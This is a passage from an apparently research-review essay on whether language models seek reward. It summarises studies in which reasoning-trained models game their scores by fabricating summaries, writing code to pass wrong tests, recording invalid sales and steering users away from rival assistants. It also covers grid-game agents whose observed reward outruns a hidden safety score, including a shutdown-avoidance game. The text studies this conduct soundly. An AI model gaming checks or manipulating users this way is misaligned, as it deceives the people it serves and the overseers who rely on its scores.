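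Commenters on the post disagreed about the model's motive. A researcher who had studied o3's reasoning wrote of this checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is". Another commenter argued that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would take such obvious bait, because an influence-seeker or a schemer would expect developers to notice the behaviour and train it away. On this view, the test works like Mallen's honest test with the cleaning robot. The reply was that the model often convinces itself that nobody will catch it, or that its developers secretly want the behaviour. An influence-seeker might also judge correctly that developers don't do major retraining over an odd number.

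### Exploiting a score after reasoning training

The o3 results come from one developer and one training run, but there is broader evidence on whether reasoning training makes models exploit their scores. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can get a high score by doing something that its users don't want. The exploits act on different parts of the scoring process:

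| Setting | The exploit | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Makes up a summary of an article whose file is empty | The answer |
| Coding (easy and hard problems) | Writes code to satisfy a test that expects a wrong result | The answer |
| Multiple choice (two versions) | Picks a wrong or misaligned option that will reportedly score highly | The answer |
| Sales | Records an invalid sale to reach a quota | The record used to compute the score |
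| Email assistant | Advises the user to ignore an email recommending a better assistant | What the user learns about the assistant |
| Customer service | Leaves out the link to a rating page when a customer is angry | Which ratings arrive |

In the data-entry, coding and multiple-choice settings, the model exploits the scoring but doesn't interfere with the reward channel. The sales setting is a borderline case because the sales record is both the model's work and the information used to score it. Customer service comes closest to a reward intervention, since the model can influence which customers send a rating. The measure is how much more often a model omits the rating link with angry customers than with friendly ones. But a model might also omit the link because it seems tactless to ask an angry person for a rating. The prompt also mentions that customers can rate the model's performance,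 but doesn't connect these ratings to training.

In all four pairs of open models compared, the model exploited its test settings more often after reinforcement learning for reasoning than before it, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding and data-entry settings and 43 percent in the others. Much of this reinforcement learning used mathematics and coding problems, which may explain why the effect was largest in the coding and data-entry settings.

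Greater ability explains part of the increase. Some earlier models made too little progress in complicated settings, such as data entry, to reach the point where they could cheat. The researchers couldn't tell whether the later models had learned particular exploits in training or had acquired a general way of reasoning that leads to them. More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. Every model tested at both low and high effort exploited its settings more at high effort, but for half of them the difference was within the margin of error.

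Unclear instructions are another rival explanation, particularly in the multiple-choice settings. A model told that the grader gives the most points for a certain answer may take this as a request for that answer. When the researchers told the models not to use the exploit, nearly all of them used it less, and in the sales setting the rate dropped almost to zero. This suggests that some of the original behaviour was misunderstanding or a willingness to do whatever nobody had forbidden. Some exploitation remained, especially in coding. At least some of these models clearly used what they knew about the scoring, but none had to choose between rival beliefs about it, so the study gives only weak evidence that they pursued reward.

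### Agents with no description of their reward

A model can also earn reward in unintended ways when it has been told nothing about the reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid games from AI safety research into text. Their prompts showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, but did not explain the goal, the reward or what counted as safe. Each game has an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what its designers wanted.

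In one game, a shortcut runs through a hazardous area, and a supervisor is present in only some episodes. All four models in the study preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent that knew about the supervisor and wanted reward would have behaved differently in the two cases, so these models were probably just taking the shortest route. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of about 28 and a hidden score of about 13, but that gap alone doesn't show that it was exploiting the supervisor's absence.

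The tomato-watering game does involve the reward channel, because the bucket makes dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was about 13 and its hidden score about 3, which suggests that it was rewarded for dry tomatoes that looked watered. But the prompt didn't describe the reward, so the gap isn't evidence that the model went to the bucket to increase its reward.

Good results can be equally misleading. In a game that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open model, earned a very high hidden score by letting the game interrupt it. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked with the letter I, for an item to collect. When the interruption came, it concluded that it had collected the item.

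The researchers told the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B that its aim in a boat race was to complete laps, to find out how much of the problem came from not knowing the task. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The reasoning version had scored 48 without that information, so stating the goal helped a good deal but didn't make up for the ordinary version's weaker play.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Training widened the gap between observed reward and hidden score. The models were already competent enough to find a strategy that earned some reward, and they settled on it before trying a safer one. The model-free robot keeps cleaning for a similar reason, but the strategy these models found first was unsafe. Training reinforced that strategy without requiring any knowledge of how the reward was produced.
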